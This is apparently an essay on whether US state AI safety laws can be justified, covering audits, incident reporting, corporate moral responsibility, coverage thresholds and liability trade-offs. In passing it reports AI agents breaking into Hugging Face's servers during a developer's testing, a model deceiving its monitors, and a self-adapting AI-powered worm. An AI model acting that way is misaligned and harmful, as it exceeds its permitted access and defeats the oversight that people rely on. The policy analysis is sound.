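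Published frameworks are less closely tied to the duty of care. According to Brookings, California requires the frameworks to cover, among other things, independent assessments, governance arrangements, protection for unreleased model weights and plans for responding to incidents. A very careful company would break the law if it never wrote any of this down, while a reckless one could comply by publishing a framework with lax thresholds and keeping to it. In a Carnegie report, Ziosi and others treat the level of detail in these frameworks as one of the main questions California still has to settle.

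A published framework has a use outside the company that wrote it. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat failure to follow industry standards and best practices as evidence of negligence. If four developers publish a precaution and a fifth doesn't take it, someone injured by the fifth can cite the other four as evidence. Ramakrishnan suggests that a legislature might go further and penalise a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution used by even one comparable company. Either way, a developer that publishes its framework helps raise the standard for its rivals, which it had no prior duty to do.

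The Illinois audit may have a moral duty behind it, although at first it doesn't seem to. English law has a similar requirement for landlords. A landlord owes his tenants a boiler that won't poison them, and although he might be able to check it perfectly well himself, he must hire a registered engineer every year and give the tenants a copy of the record. The tenants sleep next to the boiler and can't inspect it, so it seems reasonable for them to want something better than the landlord's word. People who impose a serious risk on others who can't check it for themselves may owe them some assurance as well as some care. If so, the yearly audit partly specifies that duty.

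Illinois's audit provides limited assurance. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act and its own framework, not whether its models are safe, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass. The National Law Review notes that the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report, and send both to the state within 30 days of receiving them, so the public will see some of the results.

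The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new auditing laws, has said that such contracts can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Ramakrishnan adds that former employees of the big developers founded many of the leading evaluation groups, and that some staff may still own shares in their former employers. Illinois's ban on financial conflicts covers those shares, but it can't easily address an auditor's hope that the client will hire it again.

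In September, California's Governor Newsom signed one law setting standards for organisations that employ evaluators and another creating a public register of them. A group of experts is due to recommend in November whether the state should require evaluators to work inside the companies that build the most powerful systems. Ramakrishnan thinks that depending on a developer's goodwill for access gives evaluators a powerful reason not to upset anyone. Evaluators with a right to be there would no longer depend on that goodwill.

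### What would be left if there were only one developer

If a single company trained all the world's frontier models, it would still have to test them before release and would still owe people a prompt warning when one became dangerous. The state would still have to say how soon the company must give that warning and to whom. These details specify the duty to warn, and they don't depend on there being more than one company.

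Other requirements would matter much less if there were only one developer. A common reporting format helps officials compare developers, so a lone developer could use any format it liked. A report on a fault the company had already repaired would still be useful for future laws, and might remind the company's own engineers to check the next model, but it could not help a rival avoid the same mistake. To the extent that helping rivals justifies the report, the justification depends on something the company did not owe anyone before the law existed.

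If one company had a monopoly, there would still be a reason to require audits, though not so that companies could learn from each other. The public would have at least as much reason to want an outsider to check the company's claims. Audits and evaluators make a company more likely to meet duties it already has. This is different from settling the details of a duty or creating a new benefit.

Shared learning is valuable even if no one had a prior duty to provide it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes how a developer might revise its safety policies after hearing about a new capability or risk elsewhere. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident information, including preventing repeats, spotting new risks, judging whether safeguards work and helping insurers set prices. Almost all of these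 benefits go to someone other than the company filing the report.

Developers may have a moral duty to share some safety information even when no law requires it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI knew something that every other developer running similar tests would want to know. If a warning would have taken its engineers an afternoon to write, the company should have written one, just as a passer-by who smells gas should knock on the door. But a duty to write one useful warning is much smaller than a duty to join a permanent reporting system in which most reports turn out to be useless.

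Developers share some safety information voluntarily. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among leading companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement is narrow, and little is known about how the companies use it. Its existence suggests that they think sharing benefits them, but it doesn't show that any of them would still disclose a fault that a competitor could use in an advertisement.

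The state laws should be able to do better, but so far they provide very little shared learning. The text of the California statute on Counsel Stack lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't list other developers. Officials must also strongly consider the risk to trade secrets before they pass anything on. Developers will have to rely on anonymised annual summaries. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's start a year later, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. California's summary covers critical safety incidents, so it needn't mention Hugging Face.

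This is a problem for the justification of the added part as well as for the people who run the system. If the best reason for making a company report a repaired fault is that other companies will learn from it, and they don't, much of that reason disappears. The state's own need for evidence remains, and may be enough to justify a short confidential report, but anything expensive would be harder to justify on that basis alone.

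GovAI's brief reaches a similar view on practical grounds. It finds that the regimes do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that independent parties investigate them, or that the industry learns from them. The public heard about the recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, the affected companies and the developers themselves. Even the European rules do not require independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

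The seven recommendations in Kara's brief don't all need the same justification. Requiring developers to preserve specified data and make it easier to tell whose agent did what would help a victim like Hugging Face find out who had broken in. These requirements would therefore put into practice a duty developers plausibly already had, to answer for harm. So would requiring developers to plan how to fix their failures and checking that they do. Kara's proposal to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use would close a gap that makes little moral sense, since a company whose server is under attack has no reason to care whether the attacker was being tested.

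The case for reporting near misses depends more on what other people learn, though a near miss is also a warning to the developer that had it. The case for sharing lessons across the industry depends almost entirely on what others learn. The case for independent investigations also depends on this, at least in part, because if an investigation covered the company's own failings, which the METR and Redwood one did not, other developers would learn what to change. The victim would also learn whether the company had been careless.

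The brief's proposal to try out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly, is harder to reconcile with a moral view of these duties. A safe harbour could reduce the fear of liability that Ramakrishnan describes, and something similar has worked in aviation. But a company that has wronged someone would normally owe her an explanation and perhaps compensation, and reporting to a state office shouldn't release it from either. A safe harbour that waived only the state's fine wouldn't affect her claim, but one that also kept the report out of her lawsuit would put her at a disadvantage so that the rest of the industry could learn from it.

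The Carnegie report is more sympathetic to California's approach, which it calls a critical first step. It too concludes that the state will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also suggests that the state has to work out how to sort the reports it receives. If officials handle warnings of imminent danger the same way as notes about repaired faults, they may read the warnings too late.

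## Whether the law may place these duties on a few private companies

A town that needs a lifeguard can't fairly order its best swimmer to watch the beach all summer without pay. But if a hotel opens a private beach, the town can reasonably make the hotel hire a lifeguard. Swimmers need watching in both places, but the hotel brought them to its beach and charges them to use it.

A good reason for somebody to do a job is therefore not always a good reason to make a particular person do it. Buchanan and Beitz had little need to discuss this, because they were writing mainly about states. A government exists to serve the public, and it can tax everyone who benefits from a vaccination programme. A tax could also spread the cost of the hypothetical $50 million AI safety programme over every resident. If a law makes one company run the programme, that company pays the full cost of giving residents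 the same protection.

The state could also do more of the safety testing itself. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models at the taxpayer's expense. A legislature that makes companies do the testing has to justify placing the duty on them, as well as the duty's purpose.

### Whether a company can have moral duties

The simplest justification for these legal duties is that developers already owed people the same precautions morally, but this assumes that a company can have moral duties. In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost 200 people died. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran it, yet no court held any individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. In *Group Responsibility*, the philosopher Christian List (2019) argues that the company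 itself can be to blame in such cases.

In List's account, which builds on his work with Philip Pettit, anything fit to bear responsibility must be able to make moral judgements about its choices and act on them, have access to the information those judgements require, and have enough control to choose. A company can meet these conditions if it has procedures for asking whether a plan is wrong and for stopping it if it is, whereas pedestrians caught in an accidental stampede don't meet them as a group. A frontier developer with a safety board that can block a release looks like a strong candidate for bearing responsibility.

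A company's judgement can even differ from that of everyone in it. List's example is a court with three judges, but the same can happen with three managers deciding whether to report a deceptive model. The state laws require a report only if the model's behaviour meets all three conditions in the table.

| | Deceived the developer to subvert controls? | Outside a test for deception? | Increased risk of catastrophe? | Must the company report? |
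|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manager 1** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Manager 2** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Manager 3** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company votes on each condition and follows the results, it will conclude that it must report, even though all three managers think it doesn't have to.

Many philosophers doubt that a corporation is an agent separate from its members. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez (2003) argues that a central argument for separate corporate agents rests on the fallacy of division, which assumes that whatever is true of a whole is true of each part. For example, four people can carry a piano that none of them could lift alone, but we don't conclude that a fifth agent lifted it.

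Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, grant for the sake of argument that companies have beliefs and intentions. They argue that a company still acts only through people. If those people are to blame for what they made the company do, the company had no control, like someone whose brain an evil neuroscientist has rigged. If none of the people are to blame, the company may not be either, because a disaster doesn't create a fixed amount of blame that someone has to bear. List agrees with this last point and says that wanting to avoid gaps in responsibility can't prove that companies are able to fill them.

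The comparison with the neuroscientist seems too strong, because people inside a company act under its rules and often can't make it do what they want. The final conclusion in the voting example came from a procedure that may be older than any manager's career, not from any of the managers.

In *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit*, the legal scholar John Hasnas assumes that companies can bear moral responsibility but argues that we shouldn't assign it to them, because doing so achieves nothing we couldn't achieve otherwise and conflicts with liberal values. Bhargava and Velasquez quote his view that punishing a company is collective punishment, which may deter wrongdoing but is unjust to the innocent. A company's cleaners, for example, would have had no part in a decision to hide an incident. This is a serious objection to convicting a company of a crime, but a weaker one to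 a civil fine of $1 million for a missed report, since shareholders accept the risk of business losses when they buy shares and the fine needn't imply that they did anything wrong.

Suppose the sceptics are right that companies can't have moral duties. If a legal duty is justified only when the company has a matching moral duty, then every legal duty on companies is unjustified, including the duty to pay their staff, and almost nobody believes that. A defender of moral foundations would have to find the moral duty in the people in the company or in the state that regulates it. The sceptical view also implies that a company has no moral duty to obey the law, though its managers might still be wrong to make it disobey.

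### What employees owe, and what the state owes

An engineer who finds a model deceiving the staff who monitor it ought to tell her manager. The manager ought to make sure that people outside the company hear about any serious danger, and the founders ought to have set up the company so that the warning would reach them. List distinguishes people who carry out a group's decisions, people who authorise them and people who design the organisation, and thinks that people in each role may bear some individual responsibility.

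If the law places the duty on the company, the state doesn't have to work out which of the people involved should have acted. Patricia Werhane (2015), in *Corporate Moral Agency and the Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*, cites the oil rig disaster in the Gulf of Mexico that killed eleven workers. A Korean company built the rig, a second company owned and operated it, and BP leased it. Thousands of people had some part in its construction and safety, and nobody could have traced them all. Werhane thinks companies have a "secondary" moral agency, which comes from the people who create and run them, but are not moral persons themselves.

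The duties of individuals support a legal requirement to report imminent danger better than one to commission a yearly independent audit, which no engineer personally owes the public and few could pay for. If companies can't have moral duties, the case for the Illinois audit must rest more on its benefit to the public. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues similarly about business ethics in general. It suggests pursuing corporate social responsibility as a political goal, and blames its weakness on the habit of treating companies as moral agents.

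List proposes that the law could require powerful organisations in high-stakes work to show, before they receive a licence, that they have the procedures a responsible agent needs. A developer whose safety staff had no means of stopping a dangerous release wouldn't get a licence. The law would thus help to make a company capable of having moral duties, whereas usually it enforces moral duties the company already has.

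The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) distinguish a state's duty to *protect* human rights from a company's responsibility to *respect* them. The first principle, reprinted in Shift's *Pillar 1*, requires states to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuses by businesses, including through legislation. New York could therefore justify its act by what it owes its residents, without first establishing what any developer owed them. That would satisfy people who think the law must serve some prior moral right of those it protects, but not people who think the developer must already have had a duty to report.

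Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies have a responsibility to avoid harming human rights and to deal with any harm in which they are involved. This responsibility goes beyond obeying national law and doesn't depend on governments doing their part, but no court enforces it. Chatham House, the London policy institute, applies the principles to AI and says a company should consider everyone its work affects, in any country. That would include Australians whose records an American company's AI agent might open.

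The United Nations principles apply to every business, whatever its size or sector, but they let the means vary with a company's size and with how severely it affects people, which leaves room for singling out a few. A two-person start-up doesn't need a compliance department, but if its model could help someone make a pathogen, it should take more care than a large furniture manufacturer. The state AI laws use computing power as a rough measure of danger and revenue as a rough measure of size.

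### Which companies each reason would select

Legislators have four main reasons for placing these duties on frontier developers. These companies create the danger, know the most about it, can afford precautions and profit from the activity. All four reasons apply to the largest developers, but only some apply to other companies. Apart from OpenAI, the examples below are invented.

| | Creates the danger? | Knows most about it? | Can pay? | Profits? | Covered by the state laws? |
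|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Yes | Yes | Yes | It has large revenues | Yes, with all the duties |
| **A start-up with a frontier model, $2 billion from investors and nothing to sell** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet | In part, with no civil penalty |
| **A company that builds hacking agents on a small open model** | Yes | Yes, about its agents | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| **A bank that runs thousands of agents** | In part | Only about its own incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
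| **The company that sold OpenAI its chips** | Indirectly | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A company's ability to pay is a poor reason by itself to impose a safety duty on it, because the same reason would apply to any rich company, even one that had nothing to do with the danger. Werhane similarly says that power alone doesn't show that a company must respect human rights. Wealth is more relevant once there is some other reason to impose a duty, since a company that creates a danger can't easily call a precaution excessive if it can easily afford it. Profit is also a supporting reason, because a developer that keeps the gains from a risky product has little ground for complaint when the law makes it pay to control the risk.

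The $500 million revenue threshold is a poor measure of wealth or profit. A company can take in $600 million and lose twice that. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. If a company like that trained a model above the computing threshold, it would be a frontier developer but would have none of the duties reserved for large ones. A test based on spending or assets would cover it.

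The $500 million line also gives some companies a reason to hold down their revenue. Suppose the additional duties cost $5 million a year, and a company keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit. It would need another $25 million of revenue to cover the cost, so a company that expected to take in between $500 million and $525 million would make more profit by staying just below the line. This hardly matters to a company that doubles its revenue every year, but it could matter to one that grows more slowly.

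Knowledge can be a good reason to impose a duty even on someone who caused no danger. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. The Chamberlens didn't make childbirth dangerous, but a law compelling them to reveal the design, perhaps in return for a fee, would have been easy to defend. A duty to file a short report about a repaired fault can be defended on similar grounds, provided that somebody uses the report.

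But this reason selects many more companies than the state laws do. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken into its servers before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a summary of their policy memo for Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, argue that reporting should cover the whole supply chain. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it often can't see what other people do with the model. Matias and Zhang would decide who is covered by how autonomous a system is, where people use it and which tools it can operate. (They describe New York's coverage test as based partly on the cost of training, which was true of the earlier version of the act, but their argument doesn't depend on this.)

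Their best example is a demonstration from June 2026. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to another, and that it could change its strategy as it spread. A model that runs on an ordinary machine can be trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. If the law is meant to help us learn early about dangerous AI, it is strange that nobody has to report an incident with such a worm.

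Wider coverage could send officials thousands of trivial reports from banks and hospitals, which is a good reason to give different companies different duties. A bank that loses control of its AI agents could send the state a one-page account, because it knows what happened and the account would take little work to write. It would be unreasonable to make the bank test the underlying model, which the developer built and understands much better.

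Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives several reasons for concentrating on the frontier. Society is least prepared for abilities that appear there first, and what the leading companies do tends to become the standard for everyone else. There are also so few of these companies that a state can watch them without a large new bureaucracy. That convenience wouldn't be enough alone, just as a tax inspector couldn't justify auditing only his neighbors on the grounds that they live nearby. But when a state can't supervise everybody, it is reasonable to start where the danger seems greatest.

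Ball and the Citizens and Technology Lab both dislike computing thresholds, for nearly opposite reasons. Ball worries that a fixed line will eventually cover small companies whose models are no longer at the frontier. Matias and Zhang worry that it misses dangerous systems below it. Both problems can occur together. Ball estimates that algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year. If that means developers need a fifth as much computing power for the same result, then after two years they could match a model at today's line with:

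10^26 ÷ 5 ÷ 5 = 4 × 10^24 operations

That model would be just as capable of harm but fall far outside the law's scope. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross the 10^26 threshold with models whose abilities are already familiar. Legislators should lower the threshold over time if it exists to catch dangerous abilities, but raise it to keep up with the frontier if it exists to give the state an early look at abilities that society hasn't dealt with before. California's Department of Technology has to recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027, and it needs to decide between these purposes to do that sensibly.

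### General laws that cover a handful of companies

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), imagined a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. His first mistake is to decide every case separately, so that there are no rules. New York's act avoids this mistake. Fuller treated the demand that laws not name particular people as a separate matter of fairness.

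The economist Friedrich Hayek cared more about that second demand. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) he accepted that laws have to distinguish between groups, but he wanted to prevent one group from imposing its will on another. His test was whether people inside and outside the group could both recognise the distinction as justified. They needn't all agree, as long as their opinions don't simply depend on whether they belong to the group. OpenAI's request in August for a stronger SB 53 is some evidence that the AI laws could meet this test, though OpenAI may have had other motives.

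A law can be worded generally and still be meant to single out one party. Germany's tariff of 1902 set a special rate for brown or dappled cattle that grazed high above sea level for part of the summer, in order to favour Swiss cows without mentioning Switzerland. Any company can cross the 10^26 line, and the reasons for the law will apply to most companies that do, so the line doesn't single out a party as the tariff did. American courts tolerate laws that target a company much more directly. In 2024 Congress named TikTok in a statute that required its Chinese owner to sell it or have it shut out of the United States, and the Supreme Court upheld the statute in January 2025.

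The US Constitution also guarantees equal protection of the laws, but for ordinary business regulation the courts ask only whether the legislature could have had a rational basis for its distinction. In *Railway Express Agency v. New York* (1949), the city had banned advertising on vehicles, except by businesses on their own delivery trucks. The company complained that its trucks were no more distracting than anyone else's. The Supreme Court upheld the ban because a city may address only part of a problem. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but warned that if officials can choose a few people to burden, they escape the anger they would face if the same burden fell on everyone.

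Jackson's warning matters here because almost no voter in New York runs a frontier AI company. But such companies have other means of political influence. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced in November 2025 that it would campaign against Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the State Assembly.

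If two companies pose the same danger and the law covers only one, the covered company has a fair complaint. The legislature can answer it by covering the other company as well, so the complaint is usually a better argument for widening the law than for repealing it.

### Reporting as compelled speech

Werhane thinks human rights involve reciprocal obligations, so if companies must respect our rights, we have to ask whether they have rights that we must respect. List mostly rejects this inference, because a group can be responsible for what it does without having a claim to rights of its own. Regardless of this dispute, American constitutional law gives companies a right to free speech. That right includes some protection against being forced to speak, and every report, framework and risk summary is a form of speech.

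The protection is weakest for plain facts about what a business sells. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual and uncontroversial disclosures in advertising if they aren't unduly burdensome. A report that someone stole a model's weights and a person died as a result is factual, but it isn't advertising.

Requirements to give opinions about risk are more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. In August 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California held in *NetChoice v. Bonta* that a state law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and to give the state the assessment on request. California had pointed out that the assessments would stay confidential, but the court did not think this removed the constitutional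 protection. A month later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court ruled against a law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk look similar in some respects, since they too are confidential and contain a company's judgements about danger. But the court's main worry about the children's law was that it used businesses to censor lawful speech. Writing a summary of how likely a model is to escape its developer's control doesn't require anyone to judge what other people may read. The comparison is closer for a model's written answers, which a developer might claim as speech.

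In December 2025 xAI sued California over a different law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and claimed among other things that it compels speech. President Trump signed an executive order the same month telling the Commerce Department to look for state AI laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

The constitutional objection could invalidate parts of these laws, but it has less moral weight than the phrase "compelled speech" suggests. Forcing a person to profess a belief she doesn't hold is a grave wrong. A company that must tell a state office how its model behaved is reporting facts that concern other people's safety, not professing a belief. The objection is stronger when a law makes a company publish a contested opinion as its own.

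### When large companies support regulation

The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both had reason to support bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and the bootleggers wanted the customers. Critics of AI regulation suspect a similar commercial motive when a leading developer asks for more regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and OpenAI has since asked California to extend it.

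Rules can hurt smaller rivals even when they apply equally to every company, because some costs don't grow with company size. A $2 million audit would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue 0.01% of that revenue. It would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 0.4%, or forty times as much relative to its size.

However, the state laws exempt companies below the $500 million threshold from the most expensive duties. A developer that wanted to drive out start-ups would have lobbied for audits of every company. The suspicion that developers want these rules to hurt smaller competitors is more plausible if those competitors are just above the threshold, or if future amendments lower it. Ball, who is generally wary of regulators, thinks technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors. He worries more that lawyers, doctors and media companies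 would use a powerful central regulator to hold back AI products that compete with them.

A rule may be good even if a company supports it for selfish reasons. A restaurant with a spotless kitchen might welcome hygiene inspections because they will close the dirty restaurant across the road, but the inspections still prevent food poisoning. Legislators who suspect a company's motives have reason to check who bears the burden of the rule and whether it makes anyone safer. They should be most careful about the content of the safety frameworks, because developers write these themselves and officials often know less about the technology than the companies do.

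### Accepting duties in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball would make these duties voluntary. Under his proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards for AI developers. A developer could join one of these bodies, which would then audit the developer every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort for harm that a user caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

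The private bodies would compete for business, so they might be too lenient with their clients. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and all the developers that body had certified would immediately lose their protection. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a lenient certifier.

Ball thinks developers deserve protection from misuse claims because AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. If a swindler uses the telephone to cheat a thousand people, the victims can't sue the phone company. He imagines a world of apes in which someone discovers a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence, and asks whether whoever sells the water should be liable for everything anyone does with intelligence from then on.

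The analogy is helpful but incomplete, because a developer that tests its model may know that it could help someone make a weapon, while phone companies don't usually know this about a particular service. If the owner of the spring found that one bottle in a thousand made people homicidal, it would be reasonable to expect her to stop selling the water.

The proposal is attractive because it rests the duties on consent. Simmons doubted that most citizens have consented to obey the law, but a developer that signs up for certification has clearly agreed to its terms and knowingly accepts the benefit. If companies can have moral duties, the developer would then have one to keep to the standards, even if it had none before. The objections about equal treatment and compelled speech would also be much weaker, because certification would be voluntary and open to any developer.

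But the developer's consent justifies only the burden on the developer. If a user injured someone with the help of a certified model, the injured person would no longer be able to sue the developer for ordinary carelessness, despite never having agreed to give up that right. It is as if the town persuaded the hotel to hire a lifeguard by promising that no swimmer could sue the hotel if another guest pushed him under.

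Ball could reply that lawsuits serve victims badly. He cites estimates that victims receive only about half of what defendants pay out in tort cases, compared with 85% under the American scheme for vaccine injuries. Everyone might do better with fewer injuries and less compensation. Suppose each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of suffering $1 million of harm through misuse of a model, and victims can currently expect to recover $100,000 on average after paying their lawyers. Suppose also that certification would halve the risk but remove the compensation. Each person's expected loss is then:

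Without certification: 1/10,000 × ($1,000,000 − $100,000) = $90

With certification: 1/20,000 × $1,000,000 = $50

On these invented figures, everyone can expect to benefit from certification before anyone knows who will be injured, and reducing the risk by only a tenth would be enough to break even. People who are injured anyway are worse off. A compensation fund like the one for vaccines would help them, but Ball's proposal doesn't include one. He suggests milder versions, such as removing the protection for very large harms, or presuming that a certified developer took reasonable care and letting the victim try to prove otherwise.

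The argument from expected losses may well be sound, but it rests on the good of the public and doesn't depend on the developer's consent. Buchanan would give this kind of justification for a mandatory duty.

A voluntary scheme also depends on which developers join. Protection from lawsuits is worth most to a company that expects to lose them. Ball thinks liability would be especially harsh on developers that publish their models' weights, because a court could always say that keeping the weights private would have been safer. If so, these developers would gain the most from joining. But if Ramakrishnan is right that publishing weights can reduce a company's legal risk, they would gain little from Ball's scheme.

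The bargain would also have made little difference to OpenAI's liability for the attack on Hugging Face, because Ball leaves developers fully liable for harm from their own use of their models, including when a model escapes during internal use. A certifier could still have inspected OpenAI's testing procedures, since Ball wants oversight to cover the whole company and not just the models it sells, but only if OpenAI had chosen to join. The people a developer's models endanger have no say in whether it joins.
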